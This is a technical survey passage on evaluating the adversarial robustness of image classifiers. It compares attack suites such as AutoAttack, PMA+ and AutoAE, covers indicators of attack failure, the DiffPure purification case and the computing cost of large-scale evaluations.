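| 17 attacks below PMA+, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.00 to 0.84 | 0 to 84 |

If the adversarial examples are valid, AutoAttack wrongly counted at least as many images as robust as each of these differences shows. As with PMA's lead over other single attacks, a gap of two images on one model could be due to chance, but a lead on all 29 models is good evidence that PMA+ is slightly stronger on models of this kind. Xie and colleagues report that PMA+ takes a quarter of AutoAttack's running time, so more computation can't explain its lead.

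The improvement hardly matters for estimating how robust a model is on new images. A test on 10,000 images has a margin of error of about 90 images, six times the largest difference between PMA+ and AutoAttack.

Mixing is the exception in the cascade results. On the other nine CIFAR-10 models, the 17 attacks break 7 to 18 more images than AutoAttack does, and the 15 attacks that aren't in PMA+ break at most eight more images than PMA+ does. On Mixing, those 15 break 84 more. As a result, Mixing falls from third of the ten models under AutoAttack and PMA+ to fifth under the cascade.

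The cascade also had more chances to succeed by luck, because most of its attacks start from a random point. Running AutoAttack several times with different seeds would break a few more images than running it once. Xie and colleagues didn't compare the cascade with repeated runs of AutoAttack, so we can't tell how many of the 7 to 18 images are due to the variety of attacks and how many to repeated attempts.

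The cascade's results are a poor guide to which attacks an evaluator can drop, because the number of new images an attack breaks depends on which attacks have already run. FAB ran last in the cascade and broke no new images on any model, but it broke 27 on Mixing when paired only with PMA. The 2022 attack that alternates between losses added 47 images on Mixing when paired only with PMA, and 14 as the tenth attack in the cascade.

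### Choosing attacks automatically

Liu and colleagues wrote a program, AutoAE, that chooses the attacks and the number of steps for each. It starts with an empty suite. In each round, it compares every available attack and step count and adds the pair that would break the most new images per step. It stops when no attack breaks a new image or when the next addition would exceed the limit on total steps.

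In the ten-image example, attack A breaks 0.06 images per step, B breaks 0.10 and C breaks 0.03, so the program begins with B. Adding A would then break only image 6, a gain of 0.01 per step, while adding C would break images 6, 7 and 8, a gain of 0.03, so the program adds C. A is the strongest single attack, but it would now break no more images, so the program leaves it out and stops with a suite of 150 steps that breaks eight images.

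Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share of images this method breaks. The proof relies on the fact that an attack never breaks more new images when added to a suite than when added to only part of that suite. Suppose the program's suite uses T steps in total, and the best possible suite with T steps would break a share Q* of the images. When the program has broken a share Q, adding the whole of the best suite would close the gap of Q* − Q and use T steps, so at least one attack in it must gain at least (Q* − Q)/T per step. The program's next choice does at least as well, so an attack with t steps closes at least a fraction t/T of the remaining gap. Once the suite's m attacks have used all T steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m of its original size, which is below 1/e, or 37%.

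The program's suite thus breaks at least 63% as many images as the best possible one. This guarantee is loose compared with the differences between the suites in this comparison, which are hundredths of a percentage point. If the best suite would break 30% of the images, AutoAE's suite is guaranteed to break only 19%. The guarantee also covers only the attacks the program could choose from, and only the model and images it used to build the suite. How well the suite works on other models has to be tested experimentally.

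For the usual per-pixel limit, Liu and colleagues let the program choose from five attacks, with eight step counts each, and use up to 1,000 steps in total. They ran the attacks once on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and stored the results, so the program only had to look up which images each choice succeeded on. They built the suite on an old model, 49th on its leaderboard, to see whether it would still work on stronger models. The final suite had four attacks, including Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with DLR, and MultiTargeted.

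They then tested this suite, and a second one for a limit on the total (Euclidean) size of the change, on 45 leading RobustBench models as of January 2022. On 44 of them, the suites gave a robust accuracy equal to or lower than AutoAttack did and, where figures existed, an earlier automatically built suite did. On 29, the result was lower than the best known value, though 22 of these improvements were below a tenth of a point. The largest improvement, 3.28 points, was under the Euclidean limit.

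Xie and colleagues don't compare PMA+ with AutoAE, but five models appear in both studies. The table identifies them by their ordinary accuracy. One AutoAttack column comes from the 2022 leaderboard and the other from the later study.

| Model | AutoAttack (2022) | AutoAttack (later study) | AutoAE | PMA+ | 17 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.59% | 66.53% | 66.57% | 66.52% |
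| CIFAR-10, 91.10% | 65.88% | 65.89% | 65.83% | 65.86% | 65.82% |
| CIFAR-10, 88.50% | 64.64% | 64.68% | 64.58% | 64.60% | 64.52% |
| CIFAR-100, 69.15% | 36.88% | 36.89% | 36.86% | 36.85% | – |
| CIFAR-100, 63.56% | 34.64% | 34.68% | 34.62% | 34.63% | – |

AutoAE gives a lower robust accuracy than PMA+ on four of the five models, by one to four images. AutoAttack's figures differ by the same amount between the two studies, so neither suite is clearly better. But PMA+ evidently isn't much stronger than AutoAE, which dates from 2022 and uses at most 1,000 steps. On the three CIFAR-10 models, AutoAE also comes within six images of the 17-attack cascade.

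### Which parts of AutoAttack matter?

In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured how much each part of AutoAttack contributes. They ran its attacks in the standard order on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the result after each attack. Three of their four models are ordinary adversarially trained networks, and the fourth uses the k-winners-take-all defence, which weakens gradient attacks. The table shows their success rates converted into robust accuracy. A pass is one run of the network, forwards or backwards.

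| Attacks run so far | WRN-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | k-winners | Passes per image (WRN-28-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 71.4% | 61.2% | 59.7% | 35.7% | 196 |
| + Auto-PGD, targeted | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% | 24.4% | 1,440 |
| + FAB, targeted | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 24.4% | 3,290 |
| + Square Attack | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 13.5% | 6,683 |

On the three ordinary models, the two versions of Auto-PGD break nearly all the images that any of the attacks break. On WRN-28-10, FAB and Square Attack use more than three quarters of the passes and break no further images. Results under the Euclidean limit were similar. On the k-winners model, however, Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by nearly 11 points after three gradient attacks have finished.

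AutoAttack's optional features made little difference. Melis and colleagues ran it with and without random starting points, and with and without averaging gradients over several runs. On the three ordinary models, neither feature changed the full suite's result by more than two images.

Melis and colleagues recommend using only the two Auto-PGD attacks on standard robust models and keeping the full suite for models that may have obfuscated gradients. This is sensible if an estimate to within about a point is enough. It isn't precise enough for comparing the best suites, because each of the 1,000 test images counts for 0.1 points. By the rule of three, an attack that breaks no new images out of 1,000 might still break up to 0.3% of similar images, or 30 in 10,000, which is twice PMA+'s largest lead over AutoAttack.

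The experiment also covered only the standard attack order. It shows that FAB adds almost nothing after targeted Auto-PGD, but not whether the cross-entropy attack would add anything if it ran second. An evaluator would need that result too to find the smallest possible suite.

### Scoring attacks against the best known result

Attacks that give similar robust accuracy at one perturbation budget can differ at another. In *AttackBench* (2024), Cinà, Rony and colleagues compared attacks across all budgets by recording the smallest perturbation with which each attack succeeded on each image. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models and limited each implementation to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For attacks that take a fixed budget, they searched for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded.

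The reference is the smallest change that any of the attacks found for each image. An attack's score then compares areas under two curves, both showing how robust accuracy falls as the budget grows:

score = ( ρ·ε₀ − area for the attack ) / ( ρ·ε₀ − area for the reference )

Here ρ is the model's ordinary accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the reference breaks every image. Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest changes known to fool it are 2, 4, 6 and 8 pixel steps. Then ρ is 1, ε₀ is 8, and the area for the reference is the average of the four numbers, 5. An attack that needs 2, 5 and 8 steps for the first three images and fails on the last, which counts as 8, has an area of (2 + 5 + 8 + 8)/4 = 5.75. Its score is (8 − 5.75)/(8 − 5), or 75%.

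With the per-pixel limit on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and the untargeted version 97.5%. No attack under any limit reached 100%, so even the best attack missed smaller changes that others found. Cinà and colleagues take this as a reason to combine attacks.

They also found that two implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. Under a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and about 26% in the popular library ART. ART used five random starts by default instead of one, so each search used more of the allowed passes and the attack stopped before trying smaller budgets. ART's version might do much better with more passes or a single start.

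The gap between two versions of Auto-PGD is harder to explain. On ImageNet with the per-pixel limit, the attack scored 39.1% in the original code and 97% in the AdvLib library. Cinà and colleagues note that the original uses the cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib uses DLR. However, the two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues also tested Auto-PGD with both losses on eleven ImageNet models, and robust accuracy differed by less than a point on ten of them. The loss is therefore unlikely to explain the 58-point gap, and some other difference between the programs may be responsible. An evaluator should publish the code version and settings as well as the attack's name.

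AttackBench ranks individual attacks, with the same limit on passes for each. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) apply its score to whole suites of attacks. Like AutoAE, their program adds the attack and pass limit that bring the largest gain per extra pass, but it measures gain by the average AttackBench score. It gave some attacks only 100 to 200 passes because longer runs rarely found smaller changes.

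They tested the resulting suites on 13 models that weren't used to build them. With the per-pixel limit, the new suites matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of the 13. With the Euclidean limit, they did so on 12, using 4,000 passes per image compared with up to 7,566 for AutoAttack. These comparisons cover the whole curve, whereas AutoAttack is designed to measure robustness at one budget, so they don't show which suite is better at 8/255, the usual leaderboard budget.

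The budget also affects how models rank. When Scionis and colleagues varied the per-pixel budget, each of the ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in AutoAttack's ranking.

### When the lowest figure isn't the best guide

Liu and colleagues also built a suite specifically for the top CIFAR-10 model in their comparison, and report that it lowered robust accuracy to 46.3%. This figure, one of the lowest in this literature, is probably wrong. Their general suite gave the same model a robust accuracy of 66.53%, and the 17 attacks that Xie and colleagues combined gave 66.52%. By the usual rule that the lowest figure is the tightest estimate, 46.3% would be the tightest by far, but it would also mean that the 17 attacks missed adversarial examples for about 2,000 of the 10,000 images.

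That is hard to believe, because the specialised suite contains nothing unusual. Its four attacks are MultiTargeted, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and FAB, which take 664 steps in total. The 17-attack cascade also includes targeted, cross-entropy, margin and FAB attacks, and it takes several times as many steps. Invalid adversarial examples or a misprint seem much more likely than a real drop of 20 points. Anyone with the altered images could check by running the model on each one and measuring its largest change from the original.

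Comparisons can also mislead when defences are tested with attacks of different strengths. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports robust accuracies about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's, and attributes this to its shortened version of AutoAttack. That explanation is plausible, though the paper's smaller test set could also cause a difference that large. If a new defence tested with the shortened attack beats a leaderboard figure by half a point, the lead may come entirely from the weaker attack.

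The best suite for leaderboard models may be a bad choice for other models. Square Attack breaks almost nothing on ordinary adversarially trained networks, so a program that selects attacks by their gain per step on such a network would leave it out. AutoAE's candidates didn't include it, and PMA+ and the 17-attack cascade contain no gradient-free attacks. On the k-winners model, these three suites could therefore report much higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack does, although nobody has published that test. Liu and colleagues also warn that AutoAE may perform badly if its candidate attacks are too similar. AutoAttack is the safest of these suites for a new kind of defence, preferably combined with an attack designed for that defence.

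Even when every example is valid and the attack suites are strong, the lowest known figure is only an upper bound on true robustness. An AttackBench score of 97.6% measures how close an attack comes to the best result so far, and it would fall if a new attack found smaller changes to the inputs.

Estimating the number of breakable images from the overlap between two attacks can give too low a total, because attacks that follow similar gradients tend to fail on the same images. Ecologists use the same method to estimate an animal population by catching animals twice and counting the repeats. On Mixing, PMA broke 2,680 of the correctly classified images and PGD with DLR broke 2,568, with 2,529 in common. If the two attacks succeeded independently, the total number of breakable images would be about 2,680 × 2,568 / 2,529, or 2,721. Together they had already broken 2,719, so only two would be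 left. But the 17-attack cascade broke 2,816, so both attacks had missed at least 97.

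## How can a wrong evaluation be detected?

The overlap between two attacks can't reveal adversarial examples that both missed. An evaluator can look for those examples with an attack designed for the model, or check whether the attacks already used worked properly.

### Shared blind spots

Several attacks can all overestimate robustness because they make the same mistake. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-examined a defence that compresses each picture as a JPEG file before classifying it. Because compression rounds numbers, it has no useful gradient. The developers had therefore attacked the network without the compression step and then tested the altered pictures on the full defence. Pintor and colleagues ran three attacks this way, with different searches and losses, and measured robust accuracies of 74%, 51% and 70%. An attack that took the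 compression into account reduced robust accuracy to 1%.

A shared loss can have the same effect. Defensive distillation makes the logits very large. Against this defense, the original PGD attack left 95% of images correctly classified, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 99%. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, left 0%.

Agreement between attacks is good evidence for a robustness estimate only if the attacks would be likely to fail for different reasons. Suppose two attacks each miss 10% of the breakable images. If their failures are unrelated, both attacks miss only 1% of those images. If the failures have the same cause, both miss the same 10%, and a third attack with that weakness will miss them too.

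### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack takes into account every part of the defence it targets. To break the JPEG defence, Pintor and colleagues used the method that Athalye and colleagues had devised for defences with shattered gradients.

To defeat a defence that rejects suspicious pictures, an attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) examined one such defence with a published robust accuracy of 99%. The defence's developers had tested it with an attack that ignored the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues modified PGD so that it also tried to make the network's internal features resemble those of an ordinary picture, and robust accuracy fell below 12%.

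Developers often run their own adaptive attacks, but this doesn't guarantee a reliable result. Croce and colleagues note that new adaptive attacks broke many defences that developers had already tried to test adaptively. The strength of an adaptive attack depends on how well its designer understands the defence. If the attack fails, the model may be robust or the designer may have overlooked something, so the attack's settings and code need checking as much as those of any other attack.

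### Three basic checks

Running the attack for more steps can reveal an error. If PGD keeps the best altered picture it has found, extending the same run can't undo a success, so robust accuracy shouldn't rise. A clear rise suggests a programming error. Pintor and colleagues found such an error in the PGD code of four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks), which returned the last picture of the run even if an earlier one had fooled the model. On two defences, this discarded successful attacks for 23% and 33% of the images. Auto-PGD uses different step sizes in a longer run, so a rise of a few images doesn't necessarily indicate an error.

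If robust accuracy keeps falling as the attack takes more steps, the original attack was too short. One defence, an ensemble of networks trained to give diverse answers, had 48% robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 0% under 100. But a stable accuracy doesn't prove that the attack works, since an attack with no gradient to follow also gives the same result however many steps it takes.

Another check is to remove the perturbation limit. With ε = 1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can replace any picture with any other. Accuracy must then reach zero, provided that the model assigns at least two different classes. If it levels off above zero, the attack is failing to find misclassified inputs that exist. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture into the same grey, so the best possible attack leaves an accuracy of at most 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

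The evaluator can also compare gradient attacks with a gradient-free one. A gradient attack has more information, so it should normally break more images. RobustBench flags an evaluation as potentially unreliable when the gradient-free Square Attack gives a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks in AutoAttack. The k-winners-take-all defence fails this check. Croce and colleagues run additional adaptive attacks on flagged models.

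AutoAttack's code has included automatic checks since September 2021, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Pintor and colleagues mention its warnings for random behaviour and zero gradients. They also caution that the RobustBench flag can miss flawed evaluations, because finding adversarial examples without gradients is harder and takes more computation.

### Indicators of attack failure

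Pintor and colleagues turned these checks and several others into six automatic indicators. Each one responds to a particular fault:

- the gradient is zero or the program can't compute it;
- the loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the picture;
- the attack found an adversarial example but returned a different picture;
- the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the attack's total progress;
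- the altered picture fools a substitute model but not the real defence; or
- the attack fails even without a perturbation limit.

As an example of the fourth indicator, suppose the best loss starts at 0.25, reaches 0.75 ten steps before the end of the run, and finishes at 0.78. The last ten steps contributed 0.03 of the total gain of 0.53, or about 6%, so the attack was still making progress when it stopped.

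They tested the indicators on seven defences whose evaluations were already known to be flawed, using 100 images for each. The table lists the main faults in the developers' attacks and the robust accuracy before and after those faults were corrected.

| Defence | Main faults detected | Original attack | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | No usable gradient | 95% | 1% |
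| k-winners-take-all | Unstable loss, discarded successes | 67% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Unstable loss, discarded successes | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Unfinished search | 48% | 0% |
| Adversarial example detector | Unfinished search | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack on a substitute model | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Unfinished search | 75% | 3% |

Each of the seven flawed evaluations triggered at least one indicator. No indicator was triggered by two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and the other of a network with ordinary adversarial training. With only seven flawed cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate is 65% to 100%.

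The false-alarm rate is harder to judge. Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six published robust models and removed the perturbation limit for ten images per model. The attack failed on all ten images for one model and on two to five for each of the others. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

That conclusion seems too strong for at least some of the models. Even if an unlimited search gets stuck far from the original picture, a search within 8/255 may not. One of the six models came from Rebuffi and colleagues, and on two of their CIFAR-10 models the 17-attack cascade lowered AutoAttack's figure by only 0.07 and 0.16 points. The indicator is a good reason to try a different attack, but so far it isn't evidence of a large overestimate on models like these.

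Ten images are also too few to reliably find a less common fault. If the unlimited attack fails on 10% of images, a random sample of ten includes at least one such image only 65% of the time.

### Planting adversarial examples

When an attack finds no adversarial example, we usually don't know whether one exists. To avoid this, Zimmermann and colleagues change the model so that every test picture is guaranteed to have one.

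Most classifiers first turn a picture into a list of features, and a final layer then turns the features into logits. The test keeps the feature layers and replaces the final one. For each picture, it works as follows:

- the evaluator draws random altered pictures from well inside the permitted range and at least one from its edge;
- the evaluator trains a new final layer to put the edge pictures in one class, and the original and inner pictures in the other; and
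- the developers' attack searches for a permitted change that moves the original picture into the other class.

Every edge picture is an adversarial example for the new model, because it is within the budget and the new model assigns it to a different class from the original picture. If the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly, the evaluator skips the original picture. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new model's logits to match the range of the original model's, so that if very large logits weaken an attack on the original model, they also weaken it in the test.

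The test score is the share of pictures for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and an attack needs at least 95% to pass. The evaluator also tries about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If random changes succeed nearly as often, the test is too easy, and the evaluator can learn little about the attack from it.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences with flawed evaluations, and 11 of the developers' attacks failed it. The detection rate was 85%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 58% to 96%.

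One of the failures exposed a previously unknown error in evaluation code. The attack on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues found the planted examples for only 4% of the pictures. The code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack, so the model itself kept changing. When Zimmermann and colleagues held those statistics constant and increased PGD from 20 to 75 steps, the test score rose to 100%. The robust accuracy of the original defence fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

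The test missed the two cases for different reasons. In one, the developers' attack tried to move each picture away from the class the model predicted instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's existing mistakes. The modified model always classifies the original picture correctly, so this error can't appear in the test. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder.

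Four improved attacks also failed the test, although they had greatly reduced the defences' robust accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that even stronger attacks are possible in these cases. A failed test is therefore a reason to distrust an evaluation, but it doesn't measure the attack gap. An attack that finds 60% of the planted examples won't necessarily find 60% of the natural ones, since either kind may be harder to find.

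Detectors need an additional test because an attack that ignores the detector could still find a planted example by luck. In this test, the attack has to find an altered picture that the detector rejects. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both tests.

Zimmermann and colleagues compare the test to finding an error in one line of a mathematical proof. Critics usually have to break a defence before anyone doubts its evaluation. With the planted examples, they can show that the evidence is inadequate without first designing a successful attack on the original model.

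### The DiffPure case

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise meant to drown out an attacker's changes to a picture, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise over many small steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The randomness and the long computation before classification both make attacks unreliable.

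Purifying and classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 10.6 seconds, about 190 times as long as classification alone. Nie and colleagues therefore measured robust accuracy on 512 random test images. They reported 70.64% at 8/255 with a WRN-28-10 classifier, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture.

They defended the small sample by testing eleven other CIFAR-10 models on it under the per-pixel limit. For each model, they compared AutoAttack's result on the subset with the leaderboard figure for all 10,000 images. They describe most differences as smaller than 1.5 points, and six of the eleven were. Ten of the models scored higher on the subset, by up to 3.0 points, and the average difference over all eleven was 1.2 points. The subset was probably slightly easier than the full set, but differences of this size are normal for 512 images.

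This comparison is reasonable evidence about sampling error. DiffPure's figure has a margin of error of 3.9 points. The ±0.39 that Nie and colleagues report is a tenth of that and evidently reflects variation between runs. DiffPure's lead over the best competing model is about 28 images. Since both models were tested on the same 512 images, the lead is significant under McNemar's test if they disagreed on fewer than about 200. They probably disagreed on fewer, because even unrelated failures would produce only about 224 disagreements.

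But the comparison can't detect a large attack gap on DiffPure. The other models were ordinary adversarially trained networks, on which AutoAttack works well, so their results would have matched the leaderboard even if AutoAttack had failed on DiffPure because of DiffPure's randomness or long chain of steps.

Nie and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20 random runs in their attacks. To save memory, they computed gradients by solving a second equation backwards through the purification process instead of storing every step. They checked this method on a one-dimensional example with a known gradient, and the error shrank as the steps became smaller. They also report that making the steps a tenth as large on the real defence barely changed its robust accuracy.

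They tested the same defence with several attacks, and the results varied widely:

| Attack on DiffPure (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack designed for the classifier alone | 89.58% |
| Square Attack | 85.42% |
| Auto-PGD against the diffusion model only | 85.04% |
| Earlier attack designed for purification defences | 81.40% |
| Auto-PGD against the whole defence | 75.91% |
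| AutoAttack against the whole defence | 70.64% |

Robust accuracy was 10.8 points higher under the earlier purification attack, which used approximate gradients, than under AutoAttack. Even if Nie and colleagues used different images for the two tests, sampling error would rarely produce a difference above 5.3 points, so the earlier attack must have missed many adversarial examples.

"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" cites DiffPure's high accuracy under Square Attack as direct evidence that gradient masking doesn't affect the defence. However, Square Attack has trouble with random defences. It keeps a change when the scores move towards a wrong answer, but a random defence also makes the scores move by chance, so the attack can keep useless changes and reject useful ones. The gradient attacks did better than Square Attack, but they could have done so even with incorrect gradients.

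Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that Kassis and colleagues found that earlier evaluations of diffusion purification used flawed gradients and purified each picture only once. With correct gradients and enough random runs, the robustness of these defences collapsed, even when the defence purified a picture several times and took the most common answer. Xiao and colleagues independently confirmed the findings with a system called DiffHammer.

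Talluri calls this a collapse but gives no robust accuracies. Sampling error can explain only a small part of any such drop. If the new attack uses the same 512 images, sampling error contributes nothing, and every additional image it breaks was part of the original attack gap. With a new random sample of 512 images, chance would usually change the result by less than 5.6 points.

### Automated detection and AI agents

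Talluri's program, Auto-ART, checks for gradient masking before it runs any attacks that need a lot of computation. It raises a warning when at least two of three signals exceed their thresholds. The signals are the average length of the loss gradient, the difference between results with and without gradients, and how much the gradient changes when a little noise is added to the picture.

Auto-ART detected 11 of 12 known cases of masking (92%). The 95% Wilson interval is wide, from 65% to 99%. The rate on new models may also be lower, because Talluri chose the threshold for the gradient signal to detect at least 92% of these same 12 cases.

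The gradient signal is also questionable as a measure of masking. It counts an average gradient length above 0.1 as suspicious, but the classic form of masking makes gradients vanish. A model with very large logits could have an average length near zero and pass this part of the test, so the other two signals would both have to detect the problem.

Talluri applied the gradient signal to ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. It flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy, 60.27% and 43.21%. Talluri treats their low robustness as consistent with masking, but a less robust model may simply have a loss that changes more quickly. Without independent evidence of masking, both warnings could be false alarms. Talluri acknowledges that the thresholds may need adjusting for other datasets and kinds of model.

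Better detection would be useful even for models without unusual components. Talluri cites work by Li and colleagues showing that adversarial training with TRADES can mask gradients under some settings, and RobustBench's rules wouldn't exclude such a model.

AI agents could eventually do more of the designing of adaptive attacks. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, tests whether agents built on language models can break defences against adversarial examples. According to Talluri, one agent succeeded on 75% of simplified tasks but only 13% of those that used real defence code. With a stronger language model, the figures were 54% and 21%. Success on simplified tasks was therefore a poor guide to success on real code, though newer agents may do considerably better.

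Even an unreliable agent can help find wrong evaluations, because its successful attacks are easy to verify. But the evaluator learns very little when the agent fails, because an agent that breaks only 21% of real defences would leave most of the vulnerable ones looking robust.

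## What does it cost to attack a million images?

Stronger attacks and extra checks add computing time. Xie and colleagues point out that AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the model took to train, even though the usual test sets have only 5,000 or 10,000 images. On a million images, an evaluation can take a day or several months, depending on the attack.

### A cost model

Each step of a gradient attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The attack has to use all its steps on an image that it never breaks, but it can stop at the first success on an image that it does break. The running time is therefore roughly

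time = N × ( r·S + (1 − r)·s ) × t

Here N is the number of images, r is the share that survive, S is the number of steps in the full attack, s is the average number of steps per image that does not survive, and t is the time for one forward and one backward pass.

Suppose an attack runs for up to 100 steps per image and stops as soon as it succeeds. If 70% of the images survive and the rest take 10 steps each on average, the average image takes 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73 steps, 70 of which go to images that the attack never breaks. Stopping early reduces the work by only 27%. If only 17% of the images survived, the average would be about 25 steps and the reduction 75%. Robust models therefore take longer to test, and stopping early can never reduce the work by more than the share of images that the attack breaks.

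The attack on one image usually doesn't depend on the others, so the work is easy to split across GPUs. Eight GPUs can finish in about an eighth of the time one GPU would take, though the total GPU-hours stay the same.

### How many passes AutoAttack makes

AutoAttack's published settings give the following totals for an image that survives all four attacks:

| Attack | Steps or queries | Forward passes | Backward passes |
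|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, targeted | 900 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 6,900 | 7,800 | 1,900 |

Xie and colleagues give the total as 4,900 steps. They don't explain the count, and no combination of the four numbers in the second column adds up to 4,900.

Measured counts agree with the table. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports how many passes AutoAttack made on leading models. On the top CIFAR-10 model, where 73.71% of the images survived, it averaged 5,810 forward and 1,431 backward passes per image. Dividing both numbers by 0.7371, as though only the surviving images took any work, gives 7,882 and 1,941 passes per surviving image. The paper's counts for FAB alone also include about two forward passes for each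 backward pass.

Nearly all the computation goes to images that no attack breaks. The *Supplementary Material for “Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack”* lists the number of forward passes AutoAttack made on 5,000 ImageNet images for several networks. On an undefended network, AutoAttack broke every image in 0.40 million passes. On a robust network, 38.14% of the images survived, and AutoAttack made 15.15 million passes, 38 times as many. At 7,800 passes each, the 1,907 surviving images would account for about 14.9 million, or 98% of the total.

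AutoAttack evidently runs all 100 steps of its first attack on an image even if an early step breaks it, and removes the image only before the next attack begins. On the undefended network, it made about 104 forward passes for each of the 3,837 images that the network classified correctly when unaltered, which is the length of the first attack.

### From passes to hours

The table lists published running times for AutoAttack on a single GPU. The last column divides each time by the number of surviving images.

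| Network and images | Timed by | Images | Share surviving | Time | Per surviving image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Croce and colleagues | 10,000 | 62.82% | 11.8 h | 6.8 s |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10, Euclidean limit | Croce and colleagues | 10,000 | 78.80% | 15.1 h | 6.9 s |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-100 | Croce and colleagues | 10,000 | 28.84% | 6.6 h | 8.2 s |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Croce and colleagues | 5,000 | 25.31% | 1.6 h | 4.6 s |
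| Top CIFAR-10 model | Pan and colleagues | 10,000 | 73.71% | 114.6 h | 56 s |
| Second CIFAR-10 model | Pan and colleagues | 10,000 | 72.08% | 177.0 h | 88 s |
| Swin-B, CC1M sample | Xie and colleagues | 10,000 | 16.54% | 6.2 h | 13.5 s |

The first two rows are for the same type of network on a Tesla V100 GPU. The second test took 28% longer, and 25% more images survived it, so the time per surviving image was almost the same. The network makes a much bigger difference. On the two leading CIFAR-10 models, also timed on a V100, AutoAttack took 8 and 13 times as long per surviving image as on WRN-28-10. At those rates, a million images of the same size would take about 1.3 years for one and two years for the other.

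Xie and colleagues timed PMA and AutoAttack on Swin-B with an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The table scales their times to a million images, then to the five models they tested on CC1M.

| | PMA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 images (measured) | 718 seconds | 22,328 seconds |
| One million images | 20 hours | 26 days |
| One million images, five models | 4 days | 129 days |

At an assumed price of $1 per GPU-hour, the runs in the last row would cost about $100 for PMA and $3,100 for AutoAttack. That row was calculated as if the other four models were as fast as Swin-B, but some are larger, so the real totals would probably be higher. Xie and colleagues estimated that AutoAttack would take several months, which is consistent with these totals. They report that PMA+ takes a quarter of AutoAttack's running time, so a million images would take about six and a half days per model.

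These estimates for a million images assume that the timed sample contained 10,000 images. If it contained 5,000, as the even final digits in the results suggest, all the times double.

AutoAttack's 26 days are also short for a network of this size, because few CC1M images survive the attack. On Swin-B, 54.30% of the ImageNet test images survive AutoAttack. At 13.5 seconds per surviving image, a million images with that survival rate would take 85 days.

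PMA's time may depend on the images in a similar way. Running all 100 steps on every image would require about a ninth of AutoAttack's passes on this sample, but PMA took only a thirty-first of the time. Xie and colleagues' code therefore probably stops working on each image once the attack succeeds, although their published algorithm has no such step. Slower code in AutoAttack could also explain some of the difference. If early stopping is the main reason, PMA would take about twice as long on a million images like ImageNet's.

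### Running less of the attack

The simplest way to save time is to attack fewer images or take fewer steps. Torp and colleagues, who repeated their attacks at several perturbation budgets, used 1,024 validation images per model.

Croce and colleagues shortened the attack when they measured how robustness varies between classes. They ran only Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, using 20 steps for each of three target classes, or 60 steps per image, compared with 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries in the full suite. The results differed from the full evaluation by less than half a percentage point on average. A gap of half a point would equal the standard error of a test on about 8,400 images, so the short attack is sensible for comparing classes with a thousand images each. It isn't precise enough to rank leaderboard models, many of which are less than half a point apart.

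### Learned starting points and discarded images

Adaptive Auto Attack (A3) saves time on images that survive the attack. It builds on output diversification, which finds starting points by drawing a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, then taking a few steps to increase the weighted sum of the logits.

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* examines which random weights led to successful attacks on eleven models. On most models, these weights raised the score of the class that eventually won and lowered the score of the correct class. The pattern was strong on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, where the weight on the second-ranked wrong class averaged 0.54 in attacks that made that class win. Purely random weights would average zero.

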